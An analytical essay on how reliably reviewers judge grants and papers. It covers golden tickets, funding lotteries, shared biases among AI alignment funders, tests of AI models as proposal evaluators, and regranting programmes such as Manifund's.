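The Norwegian funders averaged 3.5 to 4.7 reviewers per application. They would need 8 to 14 to reach a reliability of 0.75, which researchers often call good.

Correcting for strict and lenient reviewers would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5 percent. Reviewers the funders had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15 percent more than general panel members, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about. Most of the disagreement came from how a particular reviewer read a particular application. That could be noise, but it could also hide individual bias, since someone who always marks theory down and experiments up is neither strict nor lenient on average.

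Reliability also depends on how much the applications differ. Dam's reviewers were the least reliable in the table, yet they disagreed least in absolute terms. Their scores covered a narrow range, so they had little difference between applications to detect. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect on a larger scale. Reliability was 0.31 to 0.50 for panels that scored only the middling fellowship applications, after referees had set aside the clear successes and failures, and 0.82 to 0.85 for panels that scored every project proposal.

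The high Swiss figures may partly reflect shared error, because panel members consider the same outside reviews. But Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that expert reviewers of European Union research fellowships and training grants agreed closely even before they met.

At the other extreme, an experiment that copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found little agreement between reviewers. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) studied how 43 reviewers rated a group of 25 applications and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. Carnes and Pier's *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017) reports that agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, where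 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The reviewers then met in panels. Discussion raised agreement within a panel to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance, so each panel had reached a consensus that the others didn't share. If all the agreement within a panel was shared error, ten panel members provided about as much information as 1.4 independent advisers. Heyard and colleagues cite a similar result from Finland, where two panels reviewed the same proposals and their scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of individual reviewers' scores. A funder that wants to know how reliable its advisers are should therefore collect their scores before they discuss the proposals.

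Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reports an Australian study of how reviewers' errors affect funding. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) resampled panel members' scores to simulate drawing different reviewers. Of the 620 grants that had won funding, 59 percent would sometimes have lost. Only 9 percent of all 2,705 applications won in every draw. The 59 percent includes grants that lost in just a few draws, so it doesn't mean that most winners would change in a typical rerun.

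### Whether high scores predict good results

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers based on how many references they had.

The best-known test of how well grant review predicts success used 6,873 grants that the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute had funded over thirty years. Wang reports that Lauer, Danthi and colleagues (2015) tested whether review scores distinguished the grants that went on to produce a paper in the top tenth by citations. The scores had an area under the curve of 0.52. This is the probability that a randomly chosen grant that produced such a paper had a better score than a randomly chosen grant that didn't, with ties counting as half, so chance would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

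Lindner and Nakamura (2015) objected that nobody can test review scores on funded grants alone. Rejected applications usually leave no results to compare, and the funded ones all have similar scores. For example, if scores correlated at 0.5 with later results across all applications and an agency funded the top fifth, the correlation among the funded grants would be only about 0.26.

That is a large reduction, but it can't explain a result as weak as 0.52. If scores and results are roughly normally distributed, an area of 0.52 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04 among funded grants, and correcting for the same selection would raise it only to about 0.08. Lindner and Nakamura also object that agencies fund some low-scoring applications for reasons that the scores don't capture and often renegotiate projects after review, which could hide a stronger relationship.

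The rest of the evidence is mixed. At one biological sciences funder, reviewers' scores correlated moderately with later citations across 227 funded projects. But Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018) reviewed 105 studies and concluded that grant review is at best a weak predictor of performance, and that its clearest documented effect is a bias against innovative work.

When the American economic stimulus of 2009 gave the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute extra money, it funded 165 applications that had scored below its usual cut-off. Per million dollars, these grants had about as much citation impact as 458 grants above the cut-off, with no statistically significant difference. But the extra grants were smaller and shorter. If returns diminish as grants grow, smaller grants should achieve more per dollar, which could have hidden a real difference in quality.

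Rejected conference papers are easier to track, because authors usually publish them elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. Among those, review scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the logarithm of later citations. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

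Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at picking strong ones. Part of this contrast probably comes from the narrower range of scores among accepted papers, which alone would reduce a correlation of 0.22 to about 0.15. Reviewers did only slightly better when answering a direct question about whether a paper might have a major impact. Their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations among accepted papers, and the two committees' answers had a correlation of only 0.27 with each other.

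### The golden-ticket study

If average scores predict so little, a funder might do better to trust one enthusiastic reviewer. A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Supporters argue that averaging favours proposals nobody objects to over those that a single reviewer has good reason to believe in. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given its reviewers golden tickets since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials.

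Wang tested this idea on 10,625 papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations, another leading machine learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. The main analysis leaves out 2020, when the scoring scale was different. To compare ways of filling extra places, Wang ranked the rejected papers by several rules and took enough from the top of each list to expand the conference by 10 percent. Wang then measured how often other papers cited each one over the next two years, as a percentile among submissions from the same year.

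Wang looked for papers with a lone supporter by measuring the gap between each paper's two highest scores. A paper with scores of 8, 3, 3 and 3 has a gap of five, while one with 5, 5, 4 and 4 has no gap. Wang then adjusted the gap for the paper's average score and number of reviewers, so that it would measure only enthusiasm not already reflected in the average.

| Rule for choosing 686 rejected papers | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
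|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Most unusual support from one reviewer | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The papers with the highest averages finished 7.75 percentile points above those with a lone supporter (95 percent interval 4.35 to 11.09). Papers with a lone supporter did about as well as papers drawn by lot. Wang also paired papers with the same year, number of reviewers and average score, only one of which had a score above the acceptance threshold. Across 698 pairs, the difference in citations was 0.17 points (interval −2.60 to 2.76). A score above the threshold isn't a rare signal either, since 62 percent of the rejected papers had at least one.

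This is good evidence against giving a proposal extra credit because its reviewers were split, but weaker evidence against letting enthusiasts choose. Picking papers by their highest single score worked nearly as well as using the average, because a paper that one reviewer loves usually has a decent average too. A reviewer with only one ticket might also use knowledge that isn't reflected in the scores, and Wang had no data on how people use real tickets, so the study provides little evidence about evaluators who control their own budgets.

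The study is also limited by missing data, because Wang found citation records for only 69.8 percent of the rejected papers. Coverage was at least 96 percent up to 2021 and between 55 and 61 percent afterwards. The result could change if the untraced papers included many successes with a lone supporter, but they would need to rank about 18 percentile points above the average rejected paper for the lone-supporter rule to beat a lottery by even five points. In an analysis limited to editions up to 2022, with 86 percent coverage and three years of citations, the average score's advantage grew to 12 points.

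The finding that lone support does about as well as a lottery is less secure than the finding that it does worse than the average. Wang counted two rules as equivalent if they differed by less than five points, and chose that margin after seeing preliminary results. The test no longer shows equivalence if the margin is three points or if there are half as many places.

For an alignment funder, the main problem is the use of citations, which come from the same field as the reviewers. If machine learning researchers undervalue a kind of work, they will score it low and then fail to cite it, and the average score will look like a good predictor. Wang also compared averages, although golden tickets are supposed to find rare breakthroughs. With places for only 1 percent more papers, the range of uncertainty for the lone-supporter rule was too wide to support a conclusion.

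The missing-outcome problem was worse in earlier work on disagreement. In *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) found no link between disagreement and citations, but they could study only the 227 successful applications out of 2,063. Applications with one strong supporter and several critics had mostly been rejected, and so were left out.

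### Directors who favour disputed proposals

ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, lets its programme directors choose projects after reading the reviews. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), whose study Wang describes, found that the directors preferred proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative. The resulting projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term.

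This is compatible with Wang's result. A split vote by itself may carry no useful information, but a director who reads the reviews can see why the reviewers disagreed. A proposal that two reviewers marked down because they misunderstood it is a better candidate for funding than one in which they found a real flaw, even if the scores are identical.

The ARPA-E result also bears on how much performance a funder gives up by hedging against its reviewers' errors. Disputed proposals don't need to do better than safe ones for the hedge to be worthwhile, so long as they aren't much worse. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that they perform equally well, and short-term measures may miss the failures and successes that matter most. The study also didn't compare the directors' choices with what a lottery or the average score would have picked for the same money. It shows that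 directors can use informed discretion with little loss in measured short-term performance, but not that doing so finds better research.

### Lotteries near the funding line

Some funders now settle close decisions by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing so in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation have followed. Because the draw is random, advisers' biases towards particular research agendas don't affect its result.

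The usual method is to reject everything below a quality threshold and draw among the rest. The Swiss method, which Heyard and colleagues developed, limits the draw to proposals that the scores can't separate from the funding line. Their model treats each score as the sum of the overall average, the proposal's quality, the evaluator's strictness and noise. From this it calculates the probability that any one proposal is better than any other, and gives each an expected rank:

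expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the probability that each is better

For example, if proposal A has a 40 percent chance of being worse than B and a 10 percent chance of being worse than C, its expected rank is 1.5. The foundation then draws a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. Each proposal has a range that contains its true rank with 50 percent probability. The foundation funds proposals whose whole range is better than the line, rejects those whose whole range is worse, and enters the rest in the draw.

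In the medical fellowship panel that Heyard and colleagues analysed, the method funded five applications, rejected five and chose two of the remaining four at random. Three of the five fellowship panels needed no draw. The 50 percent range was a political choice to keep draws small, and a wider range would have left more decisions to chance.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) question the reasoning behind this method in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*. They prove that a funder that trusts its statistical model and wants to maximise expected value never needs a lottery. Like Landsburg, they argue that a lottery's expected result is a weighted average of the expected results of its possible choices, so it can't be better than the best of them.

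A lottery is useful when a funder doesn't trust its estimates of how likely each proposal is to be the best and wants to limit the worst case. Suppose two proposals have overlapping ranges of plausible quality and there is money for one. If the funder simply picks A and B is better, it had no chance of funding the better proposal. A coin toss gives it a 50 percent chance, whichever proposal is better. Goldberg and colleagues' method, MERIT, extends this to thousands of proposals. It sets each proposal's chance of funding to maximise the expected number of truly top proposals funded under the worst ranking the ranges allow, and it never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose range lies entirely above it.

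In simulations based on the Swiss model, MERIT, the Swiss lottery and choosing by the model's ranking all did about equally well on average. So a funder loses little by using a small lottery, though it also changes little. When applied to 353 Swiss project proposals, the foundation's method put 3.7 percent of them, or about 13, into the draw, each with a 54 percent chance of being selected.

A lottery is also biased if its list of entrants is biased. The five evaluators who all mark theory down by 15 points score it near 45, when it deserves 60. Because they agree closely, the range around theory's score might run only from 43 to 47. If interpretability's range ran from 48 to 52, theory would not enter the draw.

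Goldberg and colleagues allow a partial solution, in which a funder who already suspects a bias bases the ranges on outside evidence about it as well as on the scores. If earlier experiments suggested that evaluators underrate unfamiliar work by up to 15 points, the funder could raise the top of theory's range to 62, and it would overlap with interpretability's.

A funder that follows both the winners and losers of a fair lottery can also estimate what its grants achieved, because the two groups differ only by chance. With 13 proposals in a draw, it would need many rounds to learn much.

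### From single proposals to whole agendas

Single readers are probably unreliable judges of alignment research too. An evaluator judging an agenda has no finished paper to check and often disputes its premises, so there is little reason to expect better judgment than at NeurIPS. But agendas may differ in value much more than papers at one conference do. In the Swiss panels, reliability was 0.31 for similar applications and 0.85 for a full range of them. A single-reader reliability of 0.2 to 0.3 is therefore a reasonable starting point for agendas of similar value, but may be too low for agendas that differ widely.

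The effect of discussion should also apply to alignment funding, because it depends on how people influence one another rather than on what they review. Alignment evaluators who talk constantly may resemble NIH reviewers after their panel meetings more than before.

Lotteries are less suited to funding research agendas. A funder can usually divide money between agendas, and if returns diminish, splitting $10 million between two agendas is better than tossing a coin for all of it. Lotteries are more useful for choosing among individual projects, or between teams that each need a minimum sum to start.

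The evidence on prediction is the hardest to apply. Wang's results support using the average score when the goal is work that the field will soon cite, but an alignment funder wants work that will make very capable AI safer, perhaps many years later. Guthrie and colleagues' finding of a bias against innovative work seems more relevant, since evaluators of a new agenda have to accept unfamiliar premises as well as an unfamiliar method.

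Nearly all the agreement figures are upper limits on true reliability, because shared bias also raises agreement. Both NeurIPS committees, for example, came from the same pool of machine learning researchers. A funder could detect a bias common to one pool by drawing its two committees from different communities. Suppose two committees of experimentalists score a set of agendas and their scores correlate at 0.55, but the scores of a committee of experimentalists and a committee of theorists correlate at only 0.30. If the two communities are equally good judges and have no biases in common, the reliability of one committee is 0.30, and the other 0.25 came from bias the experimentalists share. Using 0.30 instead of 0.55 in the earlier example with estimates of 4 and 1 would move the logarithmic split from 68/32 to 60/40.

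## Evidence on whether alignment funders share the same biases

No one seems to have directly measured how closely alignment funders' errors match. That would require knowing the true value of each research agenda, or at least having scores from funders who hadn't consulted one another. The nearest substitute is a test in which safety researchers scored the same proposals separately.

### How far safety researchers agree

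In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well people agree when judging safety research, as a first step toward finding out whether AI models can judge it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

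Baig and colleagues took each researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question and compared it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. If scores are roughly normal, an agreement rate *p* implies this correlation between two people's judgments:

correlation = sin(π(p − 0.5))

| Researcher's confidence | Stage | Comparisons | Agreement | Implied correlation |
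|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Before discussion | 370 | 53% | 0.09 |
| Any | After discussion | 353 | 49% | −0.03 |
| Strong | Before discussion | 76 | 59% | 0.28 |
| Strong | After discussion | 65 | 68% | 0.54 |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. The margin of error on 53 percent is at least 5 points, so the true correlation before discussion could be anywhere from zero to about 0.25. If the reliability really is 0.09, a funder would have to average about 29 people's judgments to reach 0.75, compared with 8 to 14 at the Norwegian funders.

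Alignment grantmakers probably do better than this. The proposals all came from one model and had survived several rounds of selection, so they may not have differed much in quality. The researchers also worked fast. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that they had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion in that time.

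Discussion seems to have helped only confident researchers. Agreement with the other pair fell from 56 to 46 percent among researchers with weak confidence and from 49 to 42 percent among those with medium confidence. These drops could be due to chance, but people on the NIH panels also moved towards the views of others in the room and no closer to anyone else's.

Strong confidence was informative, but fewer than one in five of the comparisons after discussion came from a strongly confident researcher. A funder that listened only to confident evaluators would therefore have no advice on most proposals. Researchers could also be confident because they know what their colleagues think, in which case the higher agreement is partly due to shared bias.

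Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to sort the disagreements by cause. About 37 percent came from mistakes or gaps that more care could fix, such as misreading the proposal, not knowing about earlier work or struggling with unclear text. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique will carry over to new situations, and 21 percent from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. A funder who chooses evaluators who think differently gains these last two kinds of disagreement, because they reflect lasting differences between people. Careful reading would be an easier way to remove much of the rest.

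### What low agreement rules out

The low agreement is some evidence against a strong shared bias. If all ten researchers had overrated the same proposals, they would have agreed with one another. Shared knowledge and shared bias together can explain at most about a quarter of the variation in their judgments. So their errors in choosing between similar proposals were mostly noise and individual bias, and adding more evaluators would help a lot.

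But the test couldn't detect a bias between different kinds of agenda. Claude worked from 93 proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, all for experimental projects. These included controlling untrustworthy AI, building small examples of misaligned models to study, and supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. None were for pure theory, so if all ten researchers marked theory down by 15 points, as in the earlier example, every result in the table would be the same.

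The selection process may also have removed unfamiliar ideas before anyone scored them. Baig and colleagues used a proposal's similarity to the human-written ones as a rough measure of quality, and the AI agent that chose the final proposals favoured those with high similarity. They found that this improved the proposals but made them less original. A funder that screens applications by how much they resemble past successes also gives up originality for quality, and its evaluators never see the applications that were screened out.

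High agreement would have been just as hard to interpret, because a shared bias raises agreement as much as shared knowledge does.

### What the field favours

Surveys can compare whole research areas, which the proposal test couldn't. The largest relevant one is *Expert Survey*, in which 53 experts rated the importance and tractability of 105 technical areas of AI safety and security. They favoured early warning and monitoring of AI risks. The areas they rated as promising included better oversight of AI agents and tests for particular dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks.

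A list of favourites doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. An area that everyone rates 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that half rate 5 and half rate 1, but a funder should find out why people disagree about the second, because its committed supporters and critics might know something. It would also help to know whether people with similar backgrounds gave similar ratings. If experimentalists and theorists ranked the 105 areas in the same order, both groups would have to share any bias behind the ranking. If each group preferred its own kind of work, a funder could at least offset one bias with the other.

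The projects that training programmes offer are another sign of what the field favours. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collects projects from four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labels them by theme. Garg treats each project as a senior researcher's bet on what newcomers should learn.

These bets affect later funding because fellowships train future evaluators as well as researchers. Some of the ten researchers who scored Claude's proposals came from MATS. If most fellows learn one approach, many people will understand it well a few years later, and its reliability will rise compared with other agendas. But the number of projects depends on which mentors had time to supervise, so it is only weak evidence of what funders believe.

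### A funder that overruled most of its advisers

Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are an unusually well-documented case of a funder doubting its advisers. In 2016, MIRI, a nonprofit, was working on a mathematical theory of how highly capable agents should reason. Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers and outside academics review some of MIRI's papers. In a write-up that year, Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed work to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Despite strong reservations, it gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, partly because it was unsure of its own judgment and partly because MIRI had helped draw attention to AI risk.

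In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before, although most of its advisers were still sceptical. One reason for the increase was a very positive review of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

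Averaging the reviews would have obscured the new review's main point, that MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. In an invented example, an agenda does 50 units of good per million dollars if it succeeds and 0.5 otherwise. If one review raises the estimated chance of success from 2 to 6.5 percent, the expected value rises from about 1.5 to 3.7 units. With logarithmic returns, a small grantee's share should then grow about two and a half times, even though the agenda is still very likely to fail. The review was only one of the reasons for the larger grant, but the example shows how one informed dissenter can reasonably outweigh several sceptics.

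This is consistent with Wang's finding that lone enthusiasts are poor guides to which rejected papers will be cited. Wang had only the scores, whereas Open Philanthropy could read the reviewer's reasons and knew how good the reviewer was. But it trusted the review partly because one of its close advisers rated the reviewer highly. The same review might have had less effect if it had come from a mathematician none of its advisers knew.

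MIRI has since moved most of its effort to policy and public communication because it thinks alignment research has gone too slowly. Sceptics could take this as confirmation, but MIRI is also pessimistic about the agendas they preferred, so the outcome doesn't show who was right.

### Disagreement about interpretability

People inside the field also disagree about some of its most popular work. In a 2026 exchange, Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, judged that interpretability was probably bad for the field overall. Shlegeris knows the work well because Redwood once did interpretability research. Redwood now specialises in AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from models that are trying to cause it. AI control competes with interpretability for researchers and money.

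Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that over the previous year it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team still works on interpretability, but it now picks problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well and checks its progress with experiments.

So the field's experts don't all make the same errors about interpretability. But a dissenter makes a funder's decisions less correlated with everyone else's only if the funder takes the criticism into account. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Shlegeris is right, in which case interpretability does 1 unit of harm per million dollars, and that otherwise it does 3 units of good. The funder should then value interpretability at 1.8 units per million dollars, well below the 3 it would use if it ignored the criticism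 but still enough for a substantial grant.

DeepMind's announcement could also make funders' errors more alike. If ten evaluators lower their opinion of ambitious interpretability because they all read it, the funder has one new piece of evidence but could mistake it for ten. Funders would do better to ask each evaluator what they concluded from other evidence, such as research they supervised or results they tried to reproduce.

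### Do funders prefer work that is easy to judge?

Some critics say funders share a bias towards work whose quality is easy to see. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist whose own research is the kind that would lose out from this bias, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* (2024) that the field has drifted towards problems on which people can show progress, like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

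*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, by the pseudonymous reviewer plex, makes a similar complaint about particular funders. It calls Open Philanthropy "over-reliant on legible signals of worthiness" and too focused on model evaluations, interpretability and academics whose work won't scale to superintelligence. It also criticises Schmidt Sciences for apparently funding only academics with good credentials, and Manifund for choosing some regrantors because they are well known.

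plex says none of these funders pays their salary, but has helped with applications that raised about $2 million in total, and has friends whom some of the funders support. plex also believes that useful alignment research must work for a strongly superintelligent system, so calling a grant too legible is partly a way of saying that it belongs to the wrong agenda. Wentworth shares much of this outlook and writes for the same forum. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from two unconnected critics, for the same reason that agreement among funders is.

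The funders who replied conceded some points about openness but disputed plex's taste. Manifund replied that it was less pessimistic about AI than plex and less keen on pausing development. It asked plex to judge regrantors by their grants instead of their general views, and pointed out that it had also helped the campaign group PauseAI. A grantmaker at Longview agreed that there was little public evidence that Longview's work was useful, and offered to share more with people seriously considering giving over $100,000. After a call with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, plex reported that both were clearer about where they disagreed.

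Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is evidence against a general bias against theory, but it doesn't show whether a theorist with an odd idea and no track record could get $100,000.

A preference for legible work isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose legible and illegible proposals are equally good on average and vary equally in value. A funder's estimates of their value are unbiased, with a reliability of 0.6 for legible proposals and 0.2 for illegible ones. The funder correctly shrinks each estimate toward the average to account for its unreliability, then funds only proposals it expects to be at least one standard deviation better than average. About 16 percent of each kind are that good, but the funder will support about 10 percent of the legible proposals and 1 percent of the illegible ones, because it rarely has enough evidence to expect an illegible one to be that good.

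Detecting a real bias would require looking at proposals that scored badly. Correct shrinkage raises a low score more when the score is less reliable, so an unbiased funder should prefer the illegible proposal when two have equally poor scores. A funder that still preferred the legible one would be biased. Outsiders can't run this test because funders don't publish the scores of proposals they refused.

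plex's main remedy for Open Philanthropy, hiring people who can judge conceptual research on its technical merits, makes sense whether or not the funder is biased. In the example, raising the reliability for illegible proposals from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise the share funded from 1 percent to 10 percent without lowering the standard. The difficulty is finding those people. plex says that people with good enough strategic and technical models are scarce and their time is valuable. A funder also needs some way to recognise them, and if it relies on its existing advisers, it may hire people who share their biases.

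### Grantmakers' backgrounds

Another criticism of who becomes a grantmaker comes from someone who built up an American AI policy advocacy group on donors' money and thinks the field funds too much research and too little advocacy. The critic counted about four people with a research background for every political advocate on AI safety grantmaking teams. The critic also looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five large funders and found nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism. They typically started in safety research, then worked on building up the effective altruism community before becoming grantmakers.

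The critic also estimated that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. By that estimate, researchers make up 75 percent of the field, close to their 80 percent share of the grantmaking teams, which hire from it. If there is a shared bias towards research, replacing a few grantmakers with others from the same field would do little to reduce it.

Similar careers are still a reason to expect correlated errors. Broomell and Budescu's model implies that people who rely on the same evidence tend to reach the same opinions even if they never talk to each other. In a recent discussion of AI safety grantmaking, one participant tentatively suggested that this is already happening, because everyone reads roughly the same blog posts and spends time with the same people. This is an insider's impression, and nobody has checked whether grantmakers with unusual careers make different grants.

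The same critic says the five funders judge most AI governance applications without written criteria, and wants them to use scoring rubrics. In five years of running competitions for homelessness funding, the critic awarded points for specific results, such as providing as many apartments as a programme had promised. The critic argues that a funder with a rubric has to decide what matters most, and that other people can then challenge those choices, even if the funder sometimes overrides the points.

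The critic sent a draft to the five funders. Several people replied with corrections, but the critic thought none of them changed the main point. In the separate discussion of AI safety grantmaking, another writer reported being told in early 2026 that Coefficient Giving judged applications without a high-level strategy. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that it had, or was developing, an account of how AI safety could succeed and which projects that would require. The grantmaker added that practice might differ between teams or have changed recently. A strategy doesn't replace a rubric, but outsiders could criticise a published strategy in a similar way.

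Rubrics may help less with alignment than with housing. The ten researchers who scored Claude's proposals had a detailed guide to what each score from 1 to 5 meant, but they agreed only 53 percent of the time before discussion. The guide asked for an overall judgment, so a rubric with narrower questions might work better. But nobody can yet measure progress towards safe superintelligence the way they can count apartments. An alignment rubric written by the same group of people would probably include their shared biases, although outsiders could then at least see them.

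### Would AI evaluators be more independent?

AI models could in principle give funders many more opinions at little cost. To test the models' judgment, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other after discussion. They estimated that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time, and the worst 41 percent.

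The human figure is somewhat fragile. A few proposals appeared so often that Baig and colleagues had to remove some pairs, and removing different ones could have put the estimate between 70 and 82 percent. One researcher supplied about 40 percent of the answers, so a model could lose points just for disagreeing with that person.

The models' results are close to what luck would produce. Their scores average 52 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. If their preferences were unrelated to the researchers', scores on 92 pairs would have a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, and the best of 19 models would be expected to reach about 60 percent, which is another example of the optimizer's curse. Fable 5 may still have some real ability, because it was the only model that improved with longer reasoning in both formats Baig and colleagues tried. Its score rose from 48 to 60 percent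 when it compared pairs and from 46 to 58 percent when it scored proposals one at a time.

The models also shared a mistake. The scoring guide told researchers to ignore how well a proposal answered its research question, and the models saw the same guide. Yet on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50 percent, and the average was 33 percent. Their explanations for these choices often relied on how well each proposal answered the question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average.

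Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but the models came from eight developers and most of them failed in the same direction. A majority vote would make the wrong answer more likely, as with the misleading questions in the jury models. A funder that consulted models from several companies to get a range of views might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Earlier studies found shared errors on a much larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random wrong answers to a question with four options would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) likewise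 found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve, and that models acting as judges favour answers from models similar to themselves. Both studies tested models that are now old and used questions with known answers, so the figures may not carry over to judging research.

AI evaluators' errors could still differ from people's, which would make them useful alongside human advisers. Fable 5 matched the original researcher on 64 percent of the pairs where most of the other researchers agreed with that researcher, and on 56 percent of the pairs where most disagreed. Kimi K3 did so on 57 and 56 percent. Neither model closely followed the human consensus, although the second group had only 16 pairs. But random choices wouldn't follow it either. To improve a panel's decisions, a model needs some ability to identify good proposals, and so far this test gives little sign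 that any model has it.

Training models on human judgments might raise their scores without making them more independent. Some models did better after seeing examples of the researchers' past ratings, but the models' explanations suggest they were learning which techniques particular people liked. A model trained on a funder's past grants could learn its biases in the same way. Using a wider group of judges would help only if their biases differed. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine learning proposals drawn from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' ratings of how sound the work was. That gives models far more examples to learn from, but the labels would include any bias that machine learning reviewers share.

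Models may be more useful for finding biases than for voting. People can't forget a research question once they have read it, but a funder can show a model the same proposal with and without the question and see whether its score changes. The funder could also remove the authors' names and credentials, or describe the same project as theory and then as experiment. If changes that shouldn't matter affect the score, the model is biased, and the funder can hide that information or correct for it. The same test works on people if different evaluators see different versions, but it takes many evaluators because their scores are noisy.

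## Regranting programmes that give individuals their own budgets

If four of five committee members think theoretical alignment research is a dead end, the fifth can argue for it but usually can't fund it. Regranting gives that person a budget to spend at their own discretion, so a project needs one convinced supporter instead of a majority.

### How regranting works

The best-documented programme in AI safety is the one that Manifund has run since 2023. A grant goes through these steps:

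1. A donor gives money to the programme, plus 5 percent for Manifund's running costs. The donor can let Manifund divide the money, choose particular regrantors or nominate new ones.
2. Each regrantor gets a budget, usually between $50,000 and $400,000. Manifund can raise it for someone who makes good grants.
3. The regrantor looks for projects, often among colleagues and former students, or picks from the proposals that anyone can post on Manifund's website.
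4. The regrantor decides how much to give and normally publishes the reasons.
5. Manifund approves the grant and pays, sometimes within a week of the recommendation.

Each regrantor's budget limits how much that person can misspend. Manifund can also refuse a grant, and anyone who reads the public proposal can object to it. Regrantors handle most conflicts of interest themselves. Joel Becker passed one project to another regrantor because of a conflict, while Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a project of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs. None of these checks requires a second person to agree that the project is good. ARPA-E programme directors have similar discretion, but they read outside reviews before they choose.

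Whoever picks the regrantors decides how varied their judgments can be. In 2023, according to Manifund, an anonymous donor picked five people with strong credentials and gave them budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund picked eleven more, with budgets of about $50,000 each, and deliberately included people with little or no record of grantmaking. It now looks for people with good taste and at least five spare hours a month, and wants a mix of locations, subjects and employers, including rival AI companies. It mostly avoids people who are already grantmakers.

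Other funders have adopted the same idea on a larger scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 "Speculators", who each hold $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants between its main rounds.

### The arguments for it

The main argument for regranting is that people know things about their colleagues that a foundation can't easily find out. A researcher who has supervised someone for six months has seen how they handle a failed experiment, which an application form doesn't record. Manifund also argues that, because of diminishing returns, many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. The newcomer can fund the two or three best opportunities they know of, while the professional has already funded the obvious ones.

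Regranting is also fast. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used a small team of fund managers, took a median of 29 days to respond to applicants in the period covered by *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). But a central funder can also be fast if it simplifies its process. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, decides on its smallest grants in five days on average.

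The most important argument for regranting as a hedge is that different people make different mistakes, so a good but unfashionable agenda has several chances of finding a backer. This benefit depends on how independently the regrantors judge, because the agenda has only one chance if they all share an opinion.

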